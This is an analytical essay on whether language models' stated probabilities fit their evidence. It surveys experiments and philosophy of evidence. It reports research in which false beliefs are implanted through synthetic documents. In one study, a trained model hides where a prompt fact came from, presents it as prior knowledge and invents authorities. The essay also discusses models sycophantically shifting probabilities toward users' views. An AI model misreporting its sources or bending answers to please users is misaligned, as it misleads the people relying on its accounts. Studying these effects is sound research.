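Pre-training adjusts a model's weights so that it gives higher probability to the tokens that actually come next in its training text, whether or not the text is true. If a thousand websites copy one travel article, training on all of them pushes the model more strongly toward repeating the article's claim, although the copies give a reader no more reason to believe it than the original did.

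Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, produced a similar effect on purpose. They tested whether developers could make a model believe a chosen falsehood, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each falsehood, they wrote a description of a world in which it was true, then used another model to turn this into 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on these and the same number of ordinary web pages. The false belief typically appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 of the documents.

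An ideal thinker who took the documents for independent reports might have been convinced too, but conditionalizing on the same documents again would not have changed her beliefs. In one variation, Slocum and colleagues allowed training to make only a very restricted kind of change to the weights. The model's false beliefs were much weaker after one pass through the 40,000 documents, and became strong after ten.

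The experiment also suggests that who makes a claim has little effect on how strongly a model believes it after training. Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, believable invented ones, or none at all, and found no clear difference in the strength of the beliefs. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the beliefs on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so either change could be the cause.

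Losing the source of a claim makes later correction difficult. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who believes that a man is called Fritz because he said so, then learns that he is a pathological liar. This discovery is an undercutting defeater, which removes the support for a belief without showing that it is false. Suppose a model has retained that a museum opens on Mondays but not that the claim came from one travel website. If a user tells it that this website invents opening hours, the model cannot connect this to the museum claim, so it has no basis for lowering its confidence. People forget their sources too, but someone who remembers reading the claim on that website can reconsider it.

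### Changes that come from post-training

Suppose the people who rate a model's replies during post-training (the training that follows pre-training) like a modest tone, and their ratings lower its figure for the museum from 80% to 65%. Nobody involved has learned anything about the museum. The new number might happen to fit the evidence better, but evidence didn't cause the change. If the ratings instead reflected how often the model's 80% claims were true, training would be a crude way of responding to its track record, as the doctor did when she learned how her 90% forecasts had turned out.

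Both kinds of change seem to occur in an experiment from *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026). They wanted a single model that would believe any statement placed inside a special tag in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on documents about thousands of invented facts, with the relevant fact in the tag before each document. Then they tested it on invented facts it had never seen and counted how often it acted on the new fact without naming the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the original model did this 9% of the time, compared with 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

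A Bayesian could describe this as learning that the tag is trustworthy, since the training documents always agreed with it. The next stage is harder to describe that way. Sutradhar and Roger rewarded the model for treating the tagged fact as true without ever mentioning where it came from. The model then cited the tag less often on other kinds of question too, though the reward for silence about the source carried no information about whether the facts were true.

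A model can rely on a statement in its context and still give a false account of where the statement came from, so asking a model what its evidence is may not produce a correct answer. When the original model went along with a tagged fact, it almost always cited the prompt as the source. The trained model often presented the same kind of fact as prior knowledge, and in one example it made up authorities to support it.

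### What an implanted fact is evidence for

The false beliefs that Slocum and colleagues implanted in models were surprisingly robust. When they told a model that it had recently been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, its belief weakened only slightly. A model that had only read the falsehood in its prompt gave it up much more readily. Many of the implanted beliefs also survived a four-turn debate in which another model pointed out contradictions. More reasoning didn't help much either. With up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning, Qwen3-32B rarely reversed a conclusion it had reached early. In one case it acknowledged that 350°F was the usual advice for cakes and still settled on 450°F.

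Suppose this model says it is 95% likely that bakers normally use 450°F. On Feldman and Conee's account, the model's mental states, if it has any, may resemble those of someone who has read the figure in many textbooks and forgotten which ones. Then 95% may well fit its evidence, just as 90% fitted the evidence of the doctor with the faulty scanner. On Williamson's account, the claim that bakers normally use 450°F can't be part of the model's evidence, because it is false and so the model doesn't know it. Dunn also finds it plausible that evidence has to be true. His account would otherwise face the generality problem, since "recalling what the training texts agree on" may be a reliable process, while "recalling what invented texts agree on" is not.

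The comparison with the doctor slightly overstates the model's evidence. She could show a colleague the thousands of records behind her 90%, and the colleague could check them, but the model has only the belief that the documents produced. It is more like someone with a strong hunch and a false memory of having good reasons. Whether that supports 95% depends on how much trust such hunches deserve, which depends on the track record of the whole training process.

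The least plausible facts raise another problem for accounts that count stored beliefs as evidence. One model learned that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, when it actually weakens with the square. It used the false law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticize a passage that stated it. Such accounts must choose between two contradictory beliefs. On Dunn's account, the correct law may be part of the model's evidence in both cases, if a reliable way of retrieving it is always available. The model would then have ignored evidence it had when it solved the physics problems. But this depends on whether a retrieval process that works only when someone asks for criticism counts as available when nobody does.

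### Counting the same article twice

In the museum example, if half of all comparable museums open on Mondays, the odds that this one does start at 1 to 1. If an article like the one the user pasted in is also four times as likely to contain "open every day" when the museum opens on Mondays as when it doesn't, the article raises the odds to 4 to 1 and supports a credence of 80%.

Now suppose the article was in the model's training data, and training happened to give it exactly the right weight. When a user asks about the museum without pasting anything in, the model correctly outputs 80%. When another user pastes in the same article, the model treats it as new evidence and multiplies the odds by four again, which gives 16 to 1, or 94%, although the correct answer is still 80%. This is the same mistake as Aafira's second look through the dirty window.

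A model that gives a claim 80% and then reads an article about it often can't tell whether the 80% already takes the article into account. This is closely related to Clark Glymour's problem of old evidence, except that a scientist can usually remember that she already knew about Mercury's orbit.

Models can sometimes avoid double counting when the prompt makes the overlap clear. In Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, repeating a report changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 2.0 percentage points, and adding a second speaker who passed on the same original observation changed them by 5.7. Replacing that shared observation with two independent ones changed them by 58.7 points. The same replacement changed GPT-5.4's choices by 75.0 points and GPT-6 Sol's by 42.3. But the scenarios stated where each report came from, whereas nothing in a pasted article shows that the model already learned its contents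 in training.

### Two conversations with one model

A model can also state incompatible things in different conversations. Suppose one user says that the museum has closed for repairs, another says that it has extended its hours, and the model accepts what each user says. If a person told one friend the first claim and another friend the second, they could accuse her of inconsistency. But the model can't see either conversation from the other, so each statement may fit the evidence in its own conversation.

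What counts as evidence depends on who or what the subject is. If the subject is the model as a whole, its total evidence at noon might include what thousands of people are telling it in other chats, perhaps even the museum's manager. No reply could take all of this into account. If the subject is one run of the model, meaning the processing behind a single conversation, its evidence can include only what that run can use. The second choice fits the requirement of total evidence much better, because under the first, that requirement would make almost every reply unjustified.

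However, separating conversations doesn't excuse every conflict. The model that used the wrong law of gravity in one conversation and rejected it in another had the same retained information both times, and neither of the two different tasks gave it new evidence about gravity. Different samples from the same prompt also have the same outside evidence, but Smolin and Wilder found that they can produce different stated probabilities. These conflicts show that the model is handling the same evidence in different ways.

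### Three proposals for fixing the evidence

None of the accounts identifies a body of evidence that a critic could list and use to check every number a model states. A critic can proceed without one in at least three ways. The comparison that follows is this report's own argument and uses the invented museum figures.

| What counts as the evidence | 80% without the article | 94% with the article |
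|---|---|---|
| Whatever is in the conversation | Nothing about this museum, so 80% is only a prior | Fits, if the prior was reasonable |
| Whatever the output is sensitive to | Fits, if retraining without the article would lower the figure to 50% | Too high, if tests reveal that the article counted twice |
| The general rate and one copy of the article | Fits | Too high |

The first proposal is to **index evidence to a conversation**. This makes the evidence easy to list and explains why two chats can properly lead to different answers. But it treats everything in the weights as a prior. If the prior is 80% and an article multiplies the odds by four, conditionalization requires 94%, so the double counting is correct under this proposal. The proposal also leaves a critic little basis for objecting to the 80% in the first chat unless she can show that it was an unreasonable starting point.

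One could instead **count only information that the output is sensitive to**. If deleting the article changes the stated probability from 94% to 80%, the article counts. This is easy to test for text in the context. Testing it for information in the weights would require retraining the model without the article, which is rarely practical. If someone did retrain it, and the probability stated without any document in the context fell from 80% to 50%, they would learn that the article had already had its full effect through training.

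This proposal excuses a model for ignoring evidence. Qwen3.8-27B could nearly always identify the source with the better record, but on average the record made no difference to its choices. If information counts as evidence only when it influences those choices, the record wasn't part of the model's evidence, and ignoring it was no mistake. By the same reasoning, the scans in her files weren't evidence for the doctor who gave every patient a 50% chance of being ill. The proposal also makes evidence depend on how someone arranges a prompt. When Zhang and colleagues restated facts already in their scenarios, the effect of swapping the sources' records on Qwen3.5-27B's choices rose from 1.0 to 25.6 points. The model had learned no new facts about the sources, but on this proposal it would have gained evidence.

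A model's sensitivity to something doesn't make that thing good evidence. Changing the order of the text altered Qwen3.5-27B's choices by almost 44 points, and *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) reports that irrelevant evidence lowered models' confidence. Sensitivity tests are therefore best for answering the narrower question of what a number was based on.

The remaining option is to **stipulate an evidence base** and judge the statement against it. Dunn notes that one can stipulate a person's evidence for some purposes. A critic might specify the general rate for museums and one copy of the article, which together support 80%. Then the first chat's number fits, and the second chat's number is 14 points too high. If she specifies only the general rate, 80% is too high as well. As with ball 73, these verdicts don't conflict, because they are based on different information.

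This proposal doesn't require the model to have experiences, knowledge or stable beliefs. It can also prevent double counting, since the critic decides to count the article only once. But when a stated probability doesn't fit the evidence, the model may not be at fault. If the critic includes a notice on the museum's door that the model never received, she may correctly call 80% too high for that evidence, but she can't accuse the model of ignoring the notice. She also still needs a view about priors to say what probability the evidence base supports.

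Stipulation is the best of the three for judging a stated probability, provided that the critic chooses the base before seeing whether the museum was open. For the second chat, the base should include ordinary background information, such as how many museums open on Mondays, and the whole conversation, because the user can reasonably expect the model to have taken it into account. The choice is less obvious for the first chat. A traveller deciding whether to make the trip may care about everything on the museum's website, while a researcher testing the model's memory would leave that out. They can disagree about whether 80% fits and both be right.

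## Do models' stated probabilities change as new evidence requires?

A critic who has chosen an evidence base can add one item to it and check whether the model's stated probability changes by the right amount. Sometimes she can find a fault without adding anything. Suppose a model gives a 70% probability that a museum opens on Mondays in one response, and a 60% probability that it doesn't in another. The probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1 on any body of evidence, so no evidence fits both numbers. Someone who thinks the evidence supports only a range of probabilities, represented by a set of probability functions, might accept either number alone, but no function in the set would give both.

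### A claim and its negation

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, ran this check on Jev, a typed-decision model from the company TypeSafe. Such a model reads a text and answers a yes-or-no or multiple-choice question with a probability instead of a sentence. They used 160 texts, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applies. The labels for a medical research question, for example, were "affirmative", "negative" and "inconclusive". They asked in separate requests whether each label applied and whether it did not, which gave 480 pairs of answers. They put the same questions to Qwen3.8-27B, a general language model, and recorded both its token probability for "yes" and the probability it stated.

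| System and readout | Average distance of the pair's sum from 1 | Pairs more than 0.1 away | Pairs with both answers on the same side of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, stated | 0.064 | 19.0% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, stated | 0.122 | 11.9% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, token probability | 0.293 | 66.5% | 41.7% |

Jev did best on average, but its errors were about five times as large as random variation between its answers to identical requests would produce, and its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average. Qwen's token probabilities tended to be too low instead. In 196 of the 480 pairs, they favoured "no" both when the question was whether a label applied and when it was whether the label didn't. They were also too low when the question named the other two labels instead of using the word "not", so trouble with negation can't be the whole explanation. Qwen's stated probabilities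 were much more coherent than its token probabilities, so a test of one readout is a poor guide to the other. Some models do better still. Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for a claim and its negation added up to almost exactly 1.

A system could pass all of these tests without reading the texts by giving each label a probability of 1/3 and its negation 2/3. Coherence is necessary for a set of probabilities to fit the evidence, but it isn't sufficient.

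An earlier experiment suggested that coherence and the ability to learn from evidence might develop together. Betz and Richardson (*Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, 2023) trained small models from scratch on an artificial language in which each sentence only places one of 200 objects before or after another. The language has no numbers, so they inferred degrees of belief from the models' predictions. These degrees of belief were incoherent after the first round of training, but became more coherent when the models trained further on sentences they had generated themselves. Models that continued this training could also adjust their other degrees of belief in response to a new sentence, roughly as conditionalization requires. The result shows that text prediction can produce this behaviour in a very simple world, but not that models trained on the internet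 behave this way.

### How large an update should be

Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, imagines someone who sees wet ground and passers-by with umbrellas and infers that it has rained. She then hears that a water-splashing festival is taking place nearby. This should make her less confident of rain, and Bayes' rule in its odds form determines by how much:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

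Suppose she was 80% confident of rain, so her odds were 4 to 1. Given the wet ground and the umbrellas, the chance of a festival nearby is 5% if it rained and 40% if something else wet the ground. The likelihood ratio is 0.05/0.40 = 1/8, so news of a festival should lower her odds to 4 × 1/8 = 1/2, which is 33% confidence in rain. If she replaced the 40% with the chance of a festival on an ordinary dry day, she would treat the news as much weaker evidence than it is.

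The same news would lower a credence of 50% to 11%, but a credence of 99% only to 92.5%. A fall of 39 points is correct in one case and a fall of 6.5 points in the other. Taking logarithms removes this dependence on the starting point, because the update is then the same size wherever it begins:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

### Updates that agree with the model's own probabilities

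Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, used the logarithmic form to test models that had only learned to predict text. In one of their examples, a speaker's favourite author is either Jane Austen or William Shakespeare, and the evidence is the remark that the speaker prefers reading "social observers". They measured how probable a model made each author's name before and after the remark. They also measured how probable it made the remark after each name. This gives two quantities for any pair of options c₁ and c₂ and any evidence x:

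expected update = log [P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂)]

observed update = log [P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x)] − log [P(c₁) / P(c₂)]

For a perfect Bayesian, the two are always equal. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between them, calculated over 6,460 such comparisons in ten subject areas. It was 0.48 for a GPT-2 model with 0.14 billion parameters and 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion. Across all the models, the coefficient correlated strongly with the logarithm of the number of parameters (r = 0.906). All these results come from token probabilities, and none of the models had the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

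A high correlation doesn't mean that the updates are the right size. Take a model that always moves half as far as it should on the logarithmic scale:

| Likelihood ratio | Correct posterior from a prior of 50% | Posterior after half the update |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 20% | 33% |
| 4 | 80% | 67% |
| 16 | 94% | 80% |

If we plot the model's observed updates against the expected ones, every point lies on a straight line, so the correlation coefficient is 1. A model that moved a hundredth as far, or twice as far, would also score 1. The problem shows up in the slope of the line, which should be 1 but is 0.5.

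Imran and colleagues also report the slopes, which ranged from 0.30 to 0.48 for the ten models in their main table, so the observed updates were typically less than half the expected size. They don't know why, but suspect it has to do with the evidence sentences being far less probable than the names. Scatter also lowers the slope. The slope of an ordinary best-fit line equals the correlation multiplied by the spread of the observed updates and divided by the spread of the expected ones. Llama 3.1 8B had a slope of 0.46 and a correlation of 0.74, so its updates had about 62% of the expected spread. Errors in measuring the expected updates would flatten the line further. The models probably did update too little, but a slope of 0.46 doesn't mean that Llama moved 46% of the correct distance each time.

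Even a model with a correlation of 1 and a slope of 1 could have probabilities that fit the evidence very badly. Its prior cancels out when the observed update is calculated, so the measure doesn't test whether the prior was reasonable. For the randomly picked woman with the positive test, a model that started at 50% instead of 1 in 1,000 would make exactly the right update and end up at 95% instead of 2%. The likelihoods also come from the model itself, so a model that treated a horoscope as strong evidence about tomorrow's weather, and updated accordingly, would still get a perfect score. A strict subjective Bayesian can accept this, but on most other accounts, agreement with one's own prior is necessary for fit but far from sufficient.

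### The same check with stated numbers

In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to state all the numbers in Bayes' rule. The models were told about a man and a woman who work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. They estimated how likely it was that the man was the doctor, then estimated again after learning that one of the two had performed surgery. They also estimated what percentage of doctors and of nurses perform surgery.

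Both models came close to the posterior that their own numbers implied, as people had in an earlier study. But the test was easy, because in at least 99% of trials the models said that 0% of nurses perform surgery. If so, the person who performed the surgery must be the doctor, whatever the prior was. The result therefore shows little about whether the models can weigh a base rate against less decisive evidence.

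The order of the questions affected Claude's posterior, although it added no evidence. When Claude estimated the percentages first, it gave a posterior of 100% all 210 times. When it gave the posterior first, its typical answer was 95%. That answer is sensible if one thinks a few nurses help with surgery, but it conflicts with the 0% that Claude usually stated next.

The "hypocrisy" in the title concerns how the models judged other people. Vitali and Banaji described a person who had reasoned about such a case in the same way as the models, and asked the models how competent and moral that person was. The models condemned the person more strongly than human participants had. The moral criticism may not contradict the models' own answers, since a probability can be correct and still be offensive to state. Calling the person incompetent is harder to excuse, because the models had just reasoned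 the same way. Developers who use one model to grade another's probabilities should be careful with socially sensitive questions, because the grader may penalize a number that fits the evidence.

### True, conflicting and irrelevant evidence

The experiments in *From Evidence to Belief* compared different kinds of evidence instead of calculating an exact posterior. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions about science, trivia and arithmetic, with various passages in the prompt. These are GPT-4o's average stated confidence and accuracy on 200 science questions:

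| Passage in the prompt | Stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 73.0% |
| True supporting passage | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| About half of the true passage | 94.8% | 82.0% |
| True passage plus false versions of some of its sentences | 97.7% | 90.5% |
| Passage from another question | 86.1% | 70.0% |
| False version of the passage | 87.5% | 67.5% |

True passages raised both models' stated confidence on all three sets of questions, as well as their confidence measured by token probabilities and repeated sampling. False passages lowered GPT-4o's stated confidence, but their effect was not consistent across models and measures of confidence.

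The results for false passages are hard to interpret because the model states its confidence in whatever answer it gives, and a passage can change that answer. On arithmetic problems, false working raised GPT-3.5's stated confidence from 74% to 93%, while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. If the model had become more confident of its *original* answer, that would have been a bad mistake. But if it copied the wrong answer from the working, it had a reason for its confidence, as a student does when a textbook contains an error. To tell these cases apart, an experiment has to ask for the model's confidence in the same proposition each time.

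An irrelevant passage should not change the probability of any answer to the question, but it lowered GPT-4o's stated confidence by about 6 points. The researchers count this as a departure from Bayesian norms, though some reduction may be justified. When GPT-3.5 was given an irrelevant passage, its accuracy on the science questions fell from 67% to 53%, and its stated confidence fell by almost the same amount, from 85% to 71%. The passage was not evidence about science, but it made the model less reliable, which can be a reason for lower confidence, as it was for the pilot with hypoxia. The experiment does not establish that GPT-3.5 lowered its stated confidence for this reason.

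Explanations that reached the right answer by guesswork or from a vague memory made no significant difference to stated confidence, but they slightly raised confidence as measured by token probabilities or repeated sampling. In a separate test, both models' stated confidence was higher when the supporting passage came from an authoritative source than when it came from an anonymous one.

### One sentence at a time

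In Jhang's experiment, a model read a short description of a scene and stated the probability of a further claim about it. In separate requests, the model judged the same claim after reading the description with one extra sentence, which a person had written to make the claim either more or less likely. Jhang tested 15 configurations, each a model with particular settings, including gpt-6.1-sol, claude-sonnet-5.5 and several models small enough to run on a home computer.

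The main measure was half the difference between the probability after the strengthening sentence and the probability after the weakening one. For example, a model that says 75% after the first and 35% after the second has moved an average of 20 points in the right direction. All 15 configurations moved in the right direction on average, by 16.1 to 28.9 points. But between 5% and 25% of the individual sentences, depending on the configuration, moved the stated probability the wrong way. Many of these errors were small, and some were probably noise. When Jhang repeated an identical request, the stated probability changed by an average of 8 to 10 points for two small models and 2.3 points for gpt-6.1-sol. Some of the sentences were also ambiguous. People who checked the dataset when it was made judged that about 9% of the weakening sentences strengthened the claim.

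Nobody knows how much the models should have changed their probabilities. The people who wrote the sentences recorded only a direction, and the right amount can't be calculated from known chances, as it can with coin tosses. In the festival example, a fall from 80% to 75% and a fall from 80% to 33% would both count as correct, even though only the second fits the likelihoods given there. The experiment rules out that the models' stated probabilities ignore new evidence or generally move the wrong way, but Jhang doesn't claim that the models updated too much or too little.

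Models often gave extreme answers (5% or less, or 95% or more). This can hide an update, since a model that starts at 100% has no room to respond to a strengthening sentence. Jhang therefore also asked models for five estimates at once, each with a weight, and took the weighted average. This reduced the share of extreme answers in all 15 configurations. The share fell from 30% to 4% for the small model Qwen3-8B, and from 25% to 14% for gpt-6.1-sol. But Qwen3-8B's average movement also fell, from 18.6 points to 10.7, while gpt-6.1-sol's barely changed (25.3 to 22.8). Averaging five scattered guesses usually gives a moderate number, however strong the evidence is. If a sentence all but proves the claim, 97% is a better answer than 80%, so fewer extreme answers do not by themselves mean that the answers fit the evidence better.

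### When "someone said" it

In another version of the experiment, Jhang presented the same sentences as hearsay, introducing them with "Someone said that" instead of "Here is something else you learned". The models moved less in 13 of the 15 configurations, by 2.0 to 8.9 points, or about 11% to 37% of the original movement.

Whether such a discount is correct depends on the speaker. Suppose Aafira, the weather forecaster, is indoors and a friend tells her that the evening is clear. As before, she starts out 50% confident of a clear evening, and her credence in sun is 90% given a clear evening and 30% given a cloudy one. If the friend's remark matters to tomorrow's weather only by way of tonight's sky, she can use Jeffrey's rule:

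| How much likelier the friend is to say "clear" if it is clear | Confidence that it is clear | Confidence in sun | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No likelier | 50% | 60% | 0 |
| 4 times | 80% | 78% | +18 |
| 9 times | 90% | 84% | +24 |
| (Aafira sees the sky herself) | 100% | 90% | +30 |

With a friend in the third row, she should discount the report by a fifth, moving 24 points instead of 30. On these figures, the discounts Jhang found would be right for a speaker who is roughly 4 to 17 times as likely to say something when it is true as when it is false. That range seems reasonable for a stranger talking about everyday matters. But "someone" could be anyone, so no single discount is correct.

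The discount should also depend on how plausible the claim already was. If Aafira had been only 1% confident of a clear evening, seeing a clear sky would raise her confidence in sun by 59 points, but the word of a friend in the second row would raise it by less than 2. One of Jhang's scenes has two college football players, and the weakening sentence is that the players are all 10 years old. A small Gemma model's probability for the claim about the scene fell from 80% to 0% when it had "learned" this, but rose to 100% when someone had merely said it. The model was right not to drop to 0% on hearsay. But ignoring the remark would have left its probability at about 80%, so something else must explain the rise to 100%, perhaps just noise.

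More generally, if a speaker is even slightly more likely to say true things than false ones, their report should move Aafira's credence in the same direction as seeing the sky would, but less. In the seven configurations for which Jhang reports a direct comparison, hearsay made movements in the wrong direction more common. They rose from 16% to 22% of sentences for OLMo-2, a small model, and from 9% to 12% for gpt-6.1-sol. One possible reason is that people often say "someone said that" when they doubt the claim. If the models had picked up this convention, a few of the wrong-way movements might reflect a sensible reading of the prompt.

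A simple rule of discounting doesn't fit the pattern across models, either. OLMo-2 discounted hearsay almost only when it strengthened the claim, and gpt-6.1-sol mainly when it weakened the claim. Perhaps OLMo-2 treated the strengthening sentences as less plausible and gpt-6.1-sol the weakening ones, but Jhang didn't measure this. A test that included the speaker's record of accuracy, like Zhang and colleagues' scenarios that swapped two sources' records, would provide a much clearer standard.

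### Advice that disagrees with the model

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, tested how models respond to advice when the prompt states the adviser's accuracy. A model chose between two latitudes for a city. The researchers then told it that another language model, with an accuracy of, for example, 70%, had given the same answer or the other one, and let it change its answer. They invented the other model, so they could choose its answer and accuracy freely. They measured confidence by token probabilities, adjusted to improve their calibration.

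Suppose the model is 75% confident of its answer, so its odds are 3 to 1. If an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, the odds become 3 × 0.3/0.7, or about 1.3 to 1, and the model should keep its answer but lower its confidence to 56%. If the adviser agrees, the odds become 3 × 0.7/0.3, or 7 to 1, and the model should be 87.5% confident.

Kumaran and colleagues found two departures from this standard in Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview. First, the models were more confident of an answer when they could see that they had already given it. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. A model's own earlier answer contains no new information about where a city is, so this is another case of counting the same evidence twice. Second, the models gave too much weight to advice that disagreed with their answer compared with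 advice that agreed, so they can seem too ready to give up an answer when someone challenges it.

Part of the second result may be less irrational than it looks. The calculation treats the adviser's errors as independent of the model's own, but the model was told that the adviser had been trained on exactly the same data. Two such models will probably make many of the same mistakes. Suppose the adviser is right 80% of the time when the model is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong, which still makes 70% overall. Then agreement should raise the model's confidence only from 75% to 80%, while disagreement should lower it to 60%. Disagreement should count for more because agreement from an adviser with the same errors is weak evidence. But shared errors don't justify a stronger reaction to disagreement than the original calculation allows, because they make the correct reaction smaller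 in both directions.

### Social pressure and evidence

A model may also change its stated probability just to please the user, which researchers call sycophancy. *BASIL* (2025) proposes separating sycophantic changes from rational ones by comparing a model's updates with Bayes' rule, both with and without information about what the user believes.

Sycophancy made errors worse in models that already updated too much, but it sometimes brought the number closer to the correct one in models that updated too little. When the evidence supports 80%, the model that always moves half as far as it should gives 67%. If the user mentions that she believes the claim, and the model sycophantically adds 13 points, it will give 80%. This number fits the evidence, but the model has reached it for the wrong reason, like Halim with his wishful forecast of sun. If she had said that she *doubted* the claim,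 the same model might have gone down to 54%. Changing the user's opinion while keeping the evidence the same would expose this fault, which checking a single answer against the evidence would miss.

But a user's opinion is sometimes evidence that a model should take into account. "I work at the museum, and we open on Mondays" is excellent evidence about the museum, "I really hope it's open on Monday" is almost none, and "I think it's open on Mondays" is somewhere in between. A model that treated every opinion as pressure would ignore some of this evidence, so the test needs a standard for how much the user is likely to know, just as Jhang's needs one for "someone".

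*BASIL* also tries several remedies. One corrects the model's prior for miscalibration and then scales its posterior odds to match. For example, if the correction halves the prior odds, posterior odds of 4 to 1 become 2 to 1. Two others train the model further, rewarding it for consistency with Bayes' rule instead of for giving answers that people prefer. Both reduced reasoning errors and made the models less responsive to users' beliefs. Neither needs correct answers to train on, so they are easy to apply. But a reward for internal consistency can't correct a bad prior or a mistaken view of what the evidence indicates, just as a perfect Bayesian Coherence Coefficient doesn't guarantee fit.

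### Training a model on what the evidence supports

Developers can avoid that problem when they know the correct posterior. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studies models that recommend flights. In each of five rounds, a model sees three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It recommends one, then learns which the user preferred. An ideal Bayesian assistant starts with a probability for every set of preferences the user might have, updates these probabilities after each round, and recommends the flight with the highest expected value for the user.

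One copy of Gemma 2 9B was trained on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, including the wrong ones, and a second copy was trained on the users' real choices. On new cases, the first copy agreed with the assistant 84% of the time and the second 69%, while the original model was close to the one-third expected from guessing. The first copy's higher agreement is unsurprising, since it was trained to imitate the assistant. More informatively, when it disagreed with the assistant, it tended to favour the assistant's second choice over its third, and probes of its internal activity recovered beliefs about the user's preferences that were closer to the assistant's than the second copy's were. When the researchers transferred these beliefs into the second copy, its agreement with the assistant improved, though not to the first copy's level.

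Models learned less well from the correct answers than from the recommendations of an assistant that was sometimes wrong. This is because, after one or two rounds, the evidence leaves a user's preferences very uncertain, and the user will often choose a flight that the evidence did not favour. Training on that choice moves the model away from the recommendation it should have made. Over enough examples these shifts should cancel out, because users' choices in similar situations occur about as often as the evidence suggests. But a model can learn the same thing from the assistant's recommendations with much less noise.

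This method requires someone to write down the prior and the likelihoods, which is possible for invented flight preferences but not for most questions people ask. It also didn't train the models to state probabilities. The researchers looked at the token probabilities of the three flight numbers and at what their probes could recover, so the improvement may not carry over to the probabilities a model states to a user.

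## How much evidence stands behind a stated probability?

How far a forecaster should update depends on how much evidence they already have. Suppose one forecaster has seen one head in two tosses of an unfamiliar coin, and another has seen 20 heads in 40. If both began by treating every possible chance of heads as equally likely, as Mira did, both should now be 50% confident of heads on the next toss. After one more head, the first should be 60% confident and the second only 51%. "50%" fits the evidence in both cases, but a listener who hears only the number can't tell how much evidence the forecaster has.

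### Balance and weight

John Maynard Keynes distinguished the weight of evidence, meaning how much of it there is, from its balance, meaning which way it points and how decisively. Keynes called weight the "weight of argument". Peden (2018) keeps that phrase because some writers use "weight of evidence" to mean how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis, and lawyers typically use it to mean the balance.

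In an urn example from James M. Joyce, Jacob has less evidence than Emily, but his is more one-sided. Jacob has drawn five balls from an urn, putting each one back, and all were blue. Emily has drawn 20 from another urn, 17 blue and 3 green. Each of them then draws five more, all green.

| | Jacob | Emily |
|---|---|---|
| Draws so far | 5 blue | 17 blue, 3 green |
| Credence that the next ball is blue | 0.959 | 0.667 |
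| The same credence after five green draws | 0.500 | 0.666 |

Conditionalization gives these figures if each urn holds three balls and is equally likely to contain zero, one, two or three blue ones. After his five blue draws, Jacob is 88% confident that all three of his balls are blue, and a single green draw rules that out. Emily's green draws have already ruled out an all-blue urn, and her 17 blue draws make her 99.99% confident that two of her three balls are blue. Five more green draws lower her confidence only to 99.8%.

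How much either of them should pay for a bet on the next ball depends only on their credence, but weight affects whether they should look for more evidence before betting. Suppose each of the two coin forecasters wins a dollar for calling the next toss correctly, and may watch one extra toss first. The forecaster who has seen two tosses should call whichever side the extra toss shows, which raises her probability of winning from 50% to 60%. The forecaster who has seen 40 raises his only to 51% by doing the same.

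Karl Popper thought the following case, which Peden discusses, was a problem for anyone who treats probabilities as degrees of belief. Before seeing a coin tossed, someone is 50% confident that it will land heads. She then studies a very long record of its tosses, with equal numbers of heads and tails, and is still 50% confident. The record seems to have made no difference to her. Using Keynes's distinction, one can answer that the record left the balance of evidence unchanged but greatly increased its weight.

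### Resilience and Joyce's measure

The philosopher Brian Skyrms used "resilience" to mean how stable a probability is when new information comes in. To measure it, we list things the person might learn, work out her credence after each, and find the largest change. If the list contains only "the next five balls are green", Jacob's credence changes by 0.46 and Emily's by less than 0.001. The belief stability that Dies and colleagues measured in language models is similar, but it uses other sentences the model accepts instead of new draws.

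How resilient a credence is depends on which possible discoveries are considered. Emily's credence would drop quickly if she learned that somebody had swapped her urn for another. Resilience also differs from weight, because a person can hold a resilient credence for bad reasons. Someone who starts with a Beta(1,000, 1,000) prior will barely change her credence in heads after ten heads in a row, even though she had never seen the coin tossed before.

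Joyce proposed a measure of weight that relies on chances. Draws from an urn bear on the next ball only by way of what the urn contains, and more draws usually concentrate a person's confidence on fewer possible contents. If c(blue) is her credence that the next ball is blue, the spread of her confidence over the possible chances x is

Σ c(chance is x) × (x − c(blue))²

Joyce's measure compares the terms of this sum before and after a person gets the evidence. Before any draws, the sum is 0.139 for both people. Jacob's first five draws reduce it to 0.013, and Emily's 20 draws reduce it to 0.000007.

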